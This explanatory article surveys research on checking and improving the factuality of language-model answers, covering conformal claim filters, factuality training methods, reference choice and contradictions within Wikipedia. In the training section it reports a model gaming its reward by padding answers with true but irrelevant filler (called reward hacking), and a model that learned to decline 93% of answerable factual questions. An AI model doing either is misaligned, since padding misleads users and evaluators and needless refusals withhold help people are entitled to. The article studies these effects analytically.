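According to the paper, the small models need over 100 times less computation. The saving is large, but the paper's own table supports a figure of about 29 times for the comparison it makes. One call to gpt-oss-20b takes an estimated 1.44 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, and one call to the DeBERTa model takes 4.9 × 10¹¹. A call to Qwen3-8B takes 67 times as many operations as a DeBERTa call, and a call to DeepSeek-R1 takes about 300 times as many. The "over 100×" figure may come from averaging five ratings from gpt-oss-20b, which would take 147 times as much computation as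 one DeBERTa call. The table also assumes that every model writes 1,000 tokens, though an entailment model only has to output a score.

### Calibrating on one model and using another

The conformal guarantee assumes that calibration examples and new ones are exchangeable. To break this assumption, Chen and colleagues set the threshold using 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's hand-labelled GPT-4 examples and applied it to answers from small open models. For comparison, they also calibrated on 50 questions answered by the model being tested.

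With the GPT-4 examples, the share of fully supported answers often fell below the target, especially at high targets. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on MATH. Some entailment scorers still met the target with Qwen3-4B, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they performed worse with Llama 3.2 3B.

Chen and colleagues conclude that users must calibrate with the same generator and scorer they will deploy. This advice is sensible, but the experiment changed more than the generator. GPT-4 wrote the original answers without a document, and Mohri and Hashimoto labelled them using Google, counting subjective claims as entailed. The new answers came from models that had the document, and gpt-5-nano labelled them. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed to the shortfall.

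Calibration may not carry over to new inference settings, even when the model stays the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports tests of eight small models on four datasets, with the tasks held fixed. The tests changed either the temperature, which controls how random the output is, or the quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. These changes can alter the distribution of scores, so a test that uses the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstates how reliable the system will be under other settings. An operator who quantizes a model to cut costs should therefore recalibrate it.

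### Planted false claims

In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote plausible false claims, such as that Sydney, rather than Canberra, is the capital of Australia. The researchers then used a second prompt to check whether a language model might make the same mistake, and kept only the false claims that passed this check.

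The success rate fell sharply as the share of planted claims rose, and on MATH it dropped quickly even at 10%. The test is severe because one remaining false claim makes the whole answer count as a failure. At 10%, an answer with ten true claims gets one planted error, and the filter has to remove it.

Planting false claims also breaks exchangeability, this time without changing the questions or the model, because the new answers contain more convincing errors than the calibration answers did. Chen and colleagues put the false claims directly into the answers, so the test measures how well the scorers detect plausible errors, but not how often misleading documents would cause a model to make them.

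Adding false claims to the calibration set can restore the guarantee. When false claims were planted in the test answers at a rate of 25%, calibrating with a 10% rate still left the success rate well below target. Calibrating with a 25% rate brought it back to the target, and a 50% rate made the filter stricter than necessary. An operator would have to know the rate of false claims in new answers in advance or overestimate it.

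Recalibrating produced many more empty answers, especially on MATH. If planted claims score as high as true ones, a threshold high enough to remove them also removes most of the true claims. Recalibration can restore the guaranteed success rate, but keeping the true claims requires a scorer that can distinguish them from planted ones.

### Success rates that vary by topic

The guarantee can also hold on average but fail for some kinds of question, even when the new questions match the calibration questions. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested this on biographies GPT-3.5 wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They grouped the people by their pages' views in January 2023, from under 100 to over a million. An answer passed if it contained at most three false claims. With a single threshold for all groups,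 the error rate varied with page views and was substantially higher for obscure people.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, by Kangjun Noh and colleagues, reports a similar test that allowed no false claims. The target success rate was 80%, and the original filter succeeded for 74% of the least-viewed people, 84% of the middle group and 85% of the most-viewed.

To even this out, Cherian and colleagues guarantee the success rate for groups that the user names in advance:

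P(the answer passes | the question is in group G) = 1 − α, for every chosen group G

If the groups don't overlap, calibrating on each one separately gives much the same result. The method also handles overlapping groups, such as musicians and people with rarely viewed pages, and numerical features such as the length of the answer. It replaces the single threshold with a function of these features, fitted by *quantile regression*. This estimates the level below which a chosen share of scores should fall, rather than the average score. The new question has no known score, so the method tries possible scores, refits the function with each one and uses the largest score that doesn't exceed the threshold fitted with it. Adding a small random element makes the group success rates exact.

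In the biography experiment, this brought the error rate close to the target in every popularity group. The filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. That is fairer than the original filter, but it gives readers even less information about obscure people.

### Changing the promised level

Cherian and colleagues used two methods to keep more content. The first, *conditional boosting*, learns to combine several confidence scores so that the filter deletes as little as possible. On medical questions with a 90% target, it raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

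The second, *level-adaptive* conformal prediction, changes the target for each question. GPT-3.5 wrote a short paragraph when asked how often people need a shingles vaccine. Meeting a 90% target would have required deleting nearly all of it. The level-adaptive method kept almost the whole paragraph but guaranteed only a 63% chance that it contained no false claim.

To set these levels, the method uses separate data to learn which target would let the answer to each question keep at least 70% of its claims. It then calibrates the levels to match how often answers are correct. For example, among answers with stated levels between 70% and 80%, the share that are correct should match their average stated level. In the medical tests, stated levels ranged from 50% to 85%, and the actual rates matched them closely.

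Whether adaptive levels help depends on the reader. A doctor who can check the paragraph may prefer the full text with an accurately stated 63% chance of being free of errors to a fragment with a 90% chance, but a patient may not know what to do with medical advice at 63%. Noh and colleagues consider adaptive levels unsuitable for high-stakes uses for this reason. "Error" also has a narrow meaning here, since GPT-3.5 labelled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer, and a language model had written some of those answers.

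### Better scores with a fixed target

Noh and colleagues keep the target fixed and try to retain more content by improving the scores. Their method, MACI, scores each claim with a weighted average of three large models' estimates of the probability that it is true. The filter then goes through the claims from most to least probable, multiplying their probabilities, and stops before the product falls below a threshold.

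This takes the length of the answer into account. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. A filter that requires 90% for each claim keeps all 20, regardless of how likely they are to all be true. A filter that requires the product of the probabilities to stay above 0.75 keeps five, because 0.95⁵ is 0.77 and 0.95⁶ is 0.74. Multiplying treats errors as independent, but the guarantee holds even if they aren't, because calibration sets the threshold. MACI calibrates separately for each group, so each has its own guarantee.

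The table shows the share of claims kept with a 90% target. All three methods came within about a point of the target overall, except that Cherian and colleagues' method reached only 85% on ExpertQA.

| Dataset | Original filter | Cherian and colleagues, fixed target | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedLFQA) | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies (WikiBio) | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Expert questions (ExpertQA) | 13% | 17% | 15% |

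MACI's gain over the original filter is hard to judge because Noh and colleagues report that the filter kept 2% of medical claims, while Cherian and colleagues reported 24% on the same collection of questions with the same target. The two studies presumably scored the claims differently. MACI's lead over Cherian and colleagues' method looks more secure on the first two datasets, since even the 39% that Cherian and colleagues reported for their own method on medical questions is below 50%. But MACI still deleted three-quarters of the claims in biographies.

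### Thresholds learned from the question

Group guarantees require someone to choose the groups. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, by Aleksandr Rubashevskii and colleagues, avoids this by training a small neural network to predict a suitable filtering threshold from the text of each question. The method divides each claim's uncertainty score by the predicted threshold, so that a single calibrated threshold works for all the rescaled scores. The formal guarantee still holds only on average over questions, but it holds even if the predictions are poor.

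The researchers tested eight categories of subject, from cities to inventions. For answers by Gemma 3 12B and an 80% target, the original filter's success rate ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for movies. With the learned adjustment, all eight rates were between 78% and 81%, and the average distance from the target fell from 6.5 points to 0.9. These figures are averages over many random splits. Across splits, a category's rate typically varied by 5 or 6 points, more than with the original filter.

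The adjustment hardly changed how much the filter removed. Both versions removed over 80% of Gemma's claims on average, including 81% of the correct ones. The learned thresholds spread the errors more evenly across topics, but the underlying scores still separated true claims from false ones poorly.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply feature-dependent thresholds to lists of sampled answers. Like Quach and colleagues, they guarantee that the list contains at least one correct answer. They use the same kind of quantile regression as Cherian and colleagues, with features that estimate how hard the question is. A stricter variant adds a safety margin so that the overall success rate holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used. This margin shrinks as the calibration set grows.

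On TriviaQA with a 75% target, a single threshold covered 75% of questions overall but only 57% in the harder group. The stricter variant covered 75% both overall and in the group it covered least, and its lists averaged 1.3 answers. However, a learned threshold without the conformal correction reached 74% in that group, so most of the gain came from using the features.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, conformal lists were arguably unnecessary. With a 95% target, the basic version of the method covered 95% of problems overall and 88% in the hardest group, with an average of 2.35 answers per list. Returning only the top-scoring answer covered 96% overall and 87% in the hardest group.

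### When the questions change

These group and question adjustments don't protect against a calibration set that no longer matches the questions people ask. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing numerical representations of the prompts and giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. The method needs a batch of new prompts but no new labels, and a setting controls how conservative it is when the calibration and new prompts differ.

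Noh and colleagues tested a similar repair for MACI. They put mostly easy medical questions in the calibration set and mostly hard ones in the test set. With a 90% target, MACI's success rates in three risk groups fell to 85%, 82% and 88%. Reweighting raised them to 93%, 94% and 89%. In the middle group, the share of claims kept fell from 55% to 27%, although the researchers describe the amount of content kept as comparable. With an 80% target, the riskiest group stayed below target, at 75%.

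Reweighting assumes that only the mix of questions has changed, and that each kind of question still leads to the same kinds of error. A new model, a compressed version of the old one or a sudden rise in plausible false claims can violate this assumption. Operators then need newly labelled answers from the current system.

### Choosing among new answers

A filter can delete a doubtful claim, but it can't replace it with a better one. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a method that instead samples answers from the model and favours those whose claims score well together. Calibration determines how strongly to favour them, and the system can abstain if the model rarely produces a good enough answer. In tests, the method tracked its target and gave more useful answers than filtering did, especially when claims depended on each other, probably because choosing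 a complete answer avoids the gaps left by deleting individual steps. The method can't help when the model can't produce a good answer, and it still needs calibration data that match the questions and model in use.

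## Five training methods scored against Wikipedia and against web search

Newly labelled answers are only as informative as the reference used to label them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same model-written biographies against web search results and then against Wikipedia. Precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia, and some models changed places in the ranking.

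### One base model, five kinds of training

The study mainly aimed to check whether five published training methods make models more factual. The original papers used different models, prompts and scores, so their results weren't directly comparable. Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They tested the resulting models on 495 biography prompts from FActScore's data and 253 other fact-seeking instructions, called Alpaca-Fact. VeriScore extracted the verifiable claims and checked each one against ten web search results.

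The table shows the results for biographies.

| Model | What the training rewards | Claims per biography | Supported by web search | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No extra training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | A high share of supported claims | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | An F1@100 above the model's own average, and supported sentences | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with some credit for declining | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% |
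| FactGRPO | Supported claims, plus a small bonus for relevance | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | Short answers that fit what the model seems to know | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% |

Precision here is an average over biographies, and a biography with no claims counts as zero, so precision is lower than the share of all claims that are supported. For the base model, that share is 12.0 out of 27.6, or 43%.

None of the methods had significantly higher precision than the base model, and KnowRL's was significantly lower. FAITH ranked first only because its answers contain so little. It was trained on short answers, and its biographies average three words.

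The methods may still work despite these results, because the researchers trained each model only once and with smaller budgets than the original papers. They trained FactGRPO for about a tenth of its published number of steps, and its published gain on biographies was from 25.9% to 47.1%.

### The same claims against Wikipedia

Amatya and colleagues then rechecked the same biography claims with the same judging model, using only the subject's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. The base model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and its supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5 per biography. The four trained models that write at length also lost about twenty points of precision each. With web search, the best and worst of these five models were 7 points apart, so changing the reference affected precision about three times as much as changing the training.

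The two references led to the same verdict on 72.9% of the base model's claims. This figure and the averages imply that the claims in a typical biography split roughly as follows.

| | Wikipedia article supports the claim | Wikipedia article doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Web search supports the claim | 5.0 claims | 7.0 claims |
| Web search doesn't | 0.5 claims | 15.1 claims |

Wikipedia thus supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, while web search supported nearly everything that Wikipedia did.

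FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below the base model to above it when the reference changed, so the scores did not all drop by the same amount. FactGRPO's lead over the base model was statistically significant, while KnowRL stayed significantly below the base model. A developer deciding whether to use FactGRPO could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the reference.

### How a gap in the reference changes the ranking

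Claim counting gives a true claim that is missing from the reference the same score as a false one. Suppose two models each make ten claims about George Harrison, and web search covers every true claim but his Wikipedia article covers only some. Either model could then score lower against Wikipedia than against web search for the same answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 8 | 6 |
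| True claims that the article covers | 3 | 5 |
| Precision with web search | 80% | 60% |
| Precision with the article | 30% | 50% |

Model A is more accurate, but it loses under Wikipedia because most of its true claims are about things that the article omits. If the judge makes no mistakes and the reference contains no errors,

measured precision = t × c

where t is the share of claims that are true and c is the share of those true claims that the reference covers. For model A, c is 3/8, and for model B it is 5/6. If c were the same for every model, a narrow reference would lower the scores but keep the order. It differs when some models stick to well-known facts and others add obscure detail.

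This may be what happened with FLAME and FactGRPO. Both make fewer claims than the base model, and the claims they dropped may be the kind of detail that encyclopedia articles also leave out. The study didn't test this explanation.

Obscure subjects make the problem worse. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), language models write encyclopedias from memory, starting with one subject and moving outward to related ones. In a check of 20,092 claims, the share that evidence confirmed fell from 94.0% to 56.0% as the subjects got further from the starting point, while the share it refuted stayed under 2%. The rest were unverifiable, and their share rose as Wikipedia's coverage ran out. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model isn't asserting more falsehoods about these subjects, but this is too strong because evidence that could refute a claim is also scarce for obscure subjects. If no source gives a minor painter's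 year of birth, an invented year is as unverifiable as the right one.

Limited Wikipedia coverage could also explain part of the drop that Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's FActScore for little-known people. The model surely contained less information about them, but their Wikipedia pages probably did too.

Gaps in the reference matter even more when every claim in an answer has to pass. Wikipedia covers roughly 42% of the web-supported claims. If a reference covers each claim independently with that probability, an answer with five true claims passes only about 1% of the time. A conformal filter calibrated on such labels would delete many true claims.

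### Checking 300 claims by hand

A score can also be too low because the judge rejects claims that the evidence supports. To measure this, two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, using only the retrieved evidence and without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They gave the same label to 78% of the claims. Among these, they agreed with VeriScore on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

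VeriScore's precision is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Applying these rates to the base model's average biography gives

12.0 × 0.97 + 15.6 × 0.35 ≈ 17

supported claims out of 27.6, instead of 12. This is only a rough correction, because the rates come from a mixture of models and prompts and from claims on which the two annotators agreed, which were probably the easier ones.

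The Wikipedia verdicts were less accurate when they accepted a claim. The annotators agreed with 76% of the acceptances and 78% of the rejections. The same correction raises the number of Wikipedia-supported claims from 5.5 to about 9. That is still around half of 17, so judging errors don't explain most of the difference between the references.

The audit can't measure how many true claims the search results missed, because the annotators counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it. These misses further lower precision as an estimate of truth. Repetition can raise it. From one FactAlign biography, VeriScore twice extracted the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, in slightly different words, and counted both versions as supported.

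### True claims that don't answer the question

Counting supported claims also gives credit for *filler*, meaning claims that are true but irrelevant to the prompt. This matters more when developers use the count as a training reward. For an answer with T claims, S of them supported, the main part of FactGRPO's reward is

S ÷ (T + 1)

The full reward adds at most 0.1 for relevance. In one training run without that bonus, the researchers asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer earned 0.93, the reward for 13 claims that are all supported. If the answer had ended before that description, it would have contained no claims and earned zero. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote mostly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and earned 0.67.

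Retraining with the relevance bonus made no measurable difference. Amatya and colleagues describe the result as *reward hacking*, raising the reward without doing what the developers wanted. The reward clearly favours filler, but their figures are weak evidence that training produced more of it. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, compared with 36% to 46% across all the models that wrote at length. On Alpaca-Fact, about 25% of FactGRPO's supported claims were irrelevant, compared with 20% for the base model. A longer training run might have had a larger effect.

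The researchers had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant so that filler would not count toward precision. The table, which omits FAITH, shows precision before and after this filtering.

| Model | Biographies: before | Biographies: after | Alpaca-Fact: before | Alpaca-Fact: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
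| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |

On biographies, FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO had slightly lower precision than the base model before filtering and slightly higher precision after it, though none of these leads was significant. After filtering, FactGRPO also had a significantly higher F1@20 than the base model (0.342 against 0.325), but this lead was no longer significant at K = 23.

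These drops probably overstate the effect of filler. In the audit, annotators agreed with 99% of the relevance filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. SAFE's relevance check had a similar weakness.

A reward can also encourage a model to decline questions. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of a correct answer, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. The released KnowRL model declined 93.0% of 500 short factual questions, up from 10.2% before training. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% even though the number of correct answers fell from nine to two, because the score excludes refusals.

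### Stored pages and live search

Web search covers more than a single encyclopedia article does, but its results change over time. For FactRBench, the benchmark in *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore saved the full text of every page their searches returned, so that other researchers could grade new answers against the same pages. The searches returned about 1,500 to 2,200 pages per answer on average.

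To see what the stored pages missed, the researchers checked about 22,600 claims from 200 answers against both those pages and live Google searches. Half the answers were to questions from FactBench, a collection of real chatbot prompts, and half to questions from Reddit.

| Questions | Model | Supported: stored | Supported: live | Undecided: stored | Undecided: live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 78% | 28% | 14% |
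| FactBench | Qwen2.5 32B | 60% | 76% | 38% | 18% |
| Reddit | Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 22% |
| Reddit | Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 81% | 28% | 15% |

Live search roughly halved the share of undecided claims. This mostly raised the share of supported claims, but it also raised the share of contradicted claims by 1 to 4 points. An incomplete reference can therefore leave false claims undecided as well as true ones.

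Using live search didn't change which model did better on each set of questions, so Liu and colleagues consider the stored pages a reliable alternative. However, Llama's lead on FactBench was 8 points with the stored pages and only 2 with live search. This may be because the FactBench pages were collected by checking answers from four models, including a larger version of Llama 3.1, and so covered Llama's claims better than Qwen's. On Reddit questions, where the pages came from checking human answers, Llama lost more support than Qwen did. Two models are too few to confirm this explanation, but it would be safer to build such a store from pages collected for many different models' answers.

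### Broad sources and trustworthy ones

Wider coverage can also bring in worse sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. A Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that the service's editors had approved and once from the open web. Five reviewers with a background in EU affairs assessed many of the answers and their sources.

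Reviewers judged that 91.5% of the web-based answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of those based on the approved articles. When the articles lacked the necessary information, the model's output usually included a statement that it was missing. Among answers that addressed the question, accuracy was similar, at 89% with the approved articles and 85% with the web.

Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web-based answers and 6% of the others. These figures aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could mark an approved article only as outdated but could mark a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 objections to web sources, 87 were about trustworthiness. Common complaints were that a page was partisan or an opinion piece.

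The study concerns sources for writing answers, but the choice of sources also matters for a grader that searches the web, because a claim can pass an entailment test even if its only source is a partisan blog. Listing trusted websites in the prompt helped only a little, raising their share of citations from 12% to 21%. A grader that needs trustworthy sources should therefore search only the sites on its list, although this will leave more true claims unsupported.

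### Snapshots and repeatability

Live search also makes results hard to repeat. Fang and Mackenzie (2026) note in *FactSearch* that commercial search results can change with time, location and the version of the search service. Small changes to a system can also affect results. In Einarsson and colleagues' study, the original set-up never cited Iceland's public broadcaster, RÚV, in 287 web-based answers. A few days later, a nearly identical set-up with a different format for listing citations cited it 50 times.

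Fang and Mackenzie run their own search program, which combines results from several search engines. This gives researchers control over the settings, but Fang and Mackenzie still expect results to vary as the web changes. *OpenFC* (2026) gives its fact-checking model a cutoff date for evidence and a separate label for claims that the evidence can't settle. A cutoff helps exclude later news, but restoring a page that someone has since edited or deleted requires a stored copy.

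A dated snapshot of a large source keeps the evidence fixed and can still allow useful comparisons. Amatya and colleagues compared FactAlign's released model with the model it started from. The released model's F1@100 was 2.68 points higher with web search and 3.13 points higher with a December 2021 snapshot of Wikipedia. The snapshot search covered 33 million passages from across Wikipedia instead of one article per person. The prompts also need to stay fixed, because using a version of the LongFact prompts regenerated in 2026 shifted the same model's score by about 19 points.

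Evidence can be hard to find even in a fixed copy of a large source. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compares checking claims against small, preselected sets of evidence with checking them against full collections. In a full Wikipedia snapshot, keyword search alone missed the evidence for 25 of 128 claims that a combination of search methods found. With that combination, verdicts were almost as accurate as with preselected evidence. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web, the system correctly rejected 20 of 66 false claims when it searched the full collection, compared with 42 when the evidence was preselected.

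Snapshots also go out of date. The Icelandic service's articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they lacked answers to many questions about the 2026 debate. An old snapshot can also support a claim that is no longer true. The December 2021 Wikipedia supports the claim that Elizabeth II is queen of the United Kingdom, but she died in September 2022. A score should therefore come with the date of its reference.

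The best reference depends on the purpose. A broad snapshot suits comparisons between models because the results are repeatable, provided that it covers each model's claims about equally well. Coverage matters more when estimating how much of a model's output is true, and Liu and colleagues recommend live search when completeness is the priority. Checking a sample of claims against both references would show how much the snapshot misses for each model.

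## Wikipedia as a reference that contradicts itself

Even a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia can support a claim in one article and contradict it in another. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep et al., 2025) estimates how common this is in English Wikipedia. The study sampled 700 random facts from a snapshot dated 1 November 2024 and ran each one through CLAIRE, a system in which a language model repeatedly searches Wikipedia for conflicting passages. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and a manual check confirmed 23 of them as contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%).

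The paper reports that "at least 3.3%" of facts are inconsistent. It says "at least" because CLAIRE must have missed some contradictions. Sampling error gives an interval of about 1.6% to 5.0%, so the evidence only rules out rates below about 1.6%. The true rate could be above 5.0%, because the interval doesn't account for what CLAIRE missed. Across the whole encyclopedia, the interval corresponds to between 38 and 122 million facts.

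At a 3.3% contradiction rate, an answer with 20 claims that resemble random Wikipedia facts has about a 49% chance of including at least one that Wikipedia contradicts somewhere, assuming conflicts are independent.

### The Duke of Châtellerault

FEVEROUS is a fact-checking dataset that labels claims using Wikipedia's text and tables. One of its claims, slightly shortened, is that the first Duke of Châtellerault was François de Bourbon-Montpensier in 1492. The dataset labels this claim "supported", and the infobox (summary table) in the article on the title gives 1492 as the creation date and François as the first holder. But according to the text of the same article, François received the title in 1515 and died that year. A separate article on François gives 1492 as his year of birth. The infobox date is therefore 23 years too early, and an editor may have copied his birth year by mistake.

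A fact checker who reads only the infobox will accept the claim, even though the text contradicts it. According to Semnani and colleagues, 7.3% of the FEVEROUS claims labelled "supported" have this problem and could have been labelled "refuted" if the evidence had come from a different article. Bayer reviewed the study for Wikipedia's community newspaper in December 2025 (*At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*) and noted that nobody had yet corrected the infobox.

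### What the contradictions are about

The researchers also built WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts from articles that Wikipedia's editors treat as especially important. They favoured facts that looked likely to conflict with others, so the 35% that did doesn't represent Wikipedia as a whole. The 331 contradictions were of the following kinds.

| Kind of contradiction | Share | Description or example |
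|---|---|---|
| Number, clear difference | 31.7% | The architect Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but his birth date makes him 34 |
| Number, off by one unit | 23.0% | A text dates from the 28th century BC, or from about 2690 BC |
| Logical | 17.5% | One passage denies what another asserts, directly or by implication |
| Definition | 10.6% | Passages define or interpret the same term differently |
| Time | 7.9% | Dates, durations or the order of events differ |
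| Names | 6.0% | Passages identify different people, organisations or places |
| Category or location | 3.3% | Passages classify something differently or put it in different places |

Rates also seem to vary by subject. CLAIRE flagged 17.7% of claims in history articles, 16.9% in articles on everyday life, 9.4% in technology and 5.6% in mathematics. These figures aren't comparable with the 3.3%, because they count unconfirmed flags, and almost half the flags in the main sample were false alarms. They also can't be a simple breakdown of that sample, because CLAIRE flagged only 6.3% of its 700 facts, but nine of the ten subjects have rates above 9%. The paper suggests that precise, quantifiable subjects are easier to keep consistent. This may be true of mathematics, but more than half of the contradictions in WikiCollide involve numbers.

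CLAIRE's false alarms often came from people who share a name, from rounding, or from figures for different years. On WikiCollide's test set, it gave a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a consistent one 75.1% of the time. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may do better.

People also have to decide what counts as a contradiction. One example in the paper treats 4,800 feet and 4,737 feet as conflicting heights for Half Dome in Yosemite. Yet the dataset treats $2 as a possible rounding of $1.70, a much larger relative difference.

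### Why one contradiction is enough

The two dates for the dukedom show how, in classical logic, a reference that contradicts itself comes to entail every claim, such as that Lincoln was born in Louisville:

1. The title dates from 1492, according to the infobox.
2. So either the title dates from 1492 or Lincoln was born in Louisville, because an "or" statement is true whenever one half is.
3. The title doesn't date from 1492, because it dates from 1515, according to the text.
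4. So Lincoln was born in Louisville.

The same four steps would prove any other claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* calls a logic "explosive" if it allows this. In such a logic, if y* is the whole of Wikipedia, then y* ⇒ y for every answer y. Every model would get a perfect FActScore, and a conformal filter calibrated on the resulting labels would delete nothing. Paraconsistent logics avoid explosion, many of them by rejecting the inference from steps 2 and 3 to step 4.

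Practical judges avoid the problem by reading only a few passages, such as the five that FActScore's software retrieves for each claim. The verdict then depends on which passages the search returns. The judge should accept 1492 if it gets only the infobox and reject it if it gets only the text. If it gets both, it needs a rule for conflicts.

### Three rules for an inconsistent reference

To compare possible rules, suppose the reference consists of two passages, an infobox and the article's text. Both give François as the first duke. The infobox dates the title to 1492, while the text dates it to 1515 and gives 1515 as the year he died. Everyone knows that a title can date from only one year.

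A lenient rule, which MiniCheck uses for multiple documents, accepts a claim if at least one passage supports it. Another accepts a claim if no passage contradicts it. Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, instead use the *maximal consistent subsets* of the reference. Each is a set of statements that contains no contradiction but would contain one if any other statement from the reference were added. The example has two such subsets, one without the 1492 date and one without the 1515 date. A claim is an *inevitable consequence* if it follows from every maximal consistent subset.

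| Claim | Some passage supports it | No passage contradicts it | It follows from every maximal consistent subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title dates from 1492 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| The title dates from 1515 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| The title dates from 1515 or earlier | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| François was the first duke | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| François played chess | Reject | Accept | Reject |

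Accepting whatever some passage supports gives up consistency, since an answer could give both dates and still get full marks. It also breaks the assumption behind Mohri and Hashimoto's claim-by-claim labels, because each date has support but no passage supports both together. Rescher and Manor discuss a similar notion, the *weak consequence*, which must follow from at least one maximal consistent subset, and reject it as too broad because it also gives up consistency. Accepting claims this way can also create new errors by combining passages. The infobox's date and the text's year of death together suggest that François was duke for 23 years, which neither passage states.

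A rule that only requires that no passage contradict a claim accepts anything the reference doesn't mention, such as François playing chess. VeriScore avoids this by also requiring support. But even the combined rule rejects the correct date, 1515, and in general one mistaken page is enough to reject a true claim. Adding text to the reference can cause a previously accepted claim to be rejected, so the rule isn't monotonic. Applying it fully also requires searching the whole reference.

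The combined rule can also miss contradictions if it checks passages one at a time, because some passages contradict a claim only when read together. For example, WikiCollide includes the claim that the first decipherable Egyptian sentence dates from the 28th century BC. One passage links the sentence to a seal impression from the tomb of the pharaoh Seth-Peribsen, and another dates that impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century BC.

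Requiring a claim to follow from every maximal consistent subset catches this case, because one of the subsets leaves out the 28th-century date. The accepted claims are also always consistent with each other, as Batens (2003) notes in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*. But the rule also rejects the link to the tomb and the date of the seal impression, since any one of the three statements could be the mistake. It is also impractical, because the number of subsets doubles with each independent conflict, so 20 conflicts produce over a million.

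Rescher and Manor consider inevitable consequences too narrow. As a compromise, they prefer some of the subsets and accept what follows from all the preferred ones. Preferring the subset with the 1515 date would give the right answer about the dukedom. But the reason for preferring it has to come from outside the logic, for example from knowing that kings rarely give dukedoms to newborns.

### ConflictScore

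Instead of deciding which source is right, a grader can measure how much of an answer relies on disputed evidence. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split an answer into claims and have a language model compare each claim with each document separately. A document can support a claim, contradict it or be irrelevant. They then calculate two scores:

CS-C = (claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts) ÷ (all claims)

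CS-R = the average over claims of (contradicting documents) ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better. Given the two passages about the dukedom, the claim that the title dates from 1492 counts as conflicting, with a ratio of 1/2. In an example from the paper, all six claims in an answer have a supporting document, so the answer's FActScore would be 100%. Four of the claims also have a contradicting document, so the answer's CS-C is 0.67.

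CS-C needs to be paired with a measure of support. A claim that every document contradicts doesn't count as conflicting, so an answer made up entirely of such claims would get a perfect CS-C of 0 but the worst possible CS-R of 1.

To test the labelling, the researchers combined existing datasets into ConflictBench, which has 2,293 claims with documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified 90% of the conflicts and 98% of the cases without one. More than half of the examples come from datasets whose creators planted false passages, and natural disagreements may be harder to spot. The researchers also examined a sample of 50 apparent errors and attributed 28 of them to wrong or noisy dataset labels rather than to the model.

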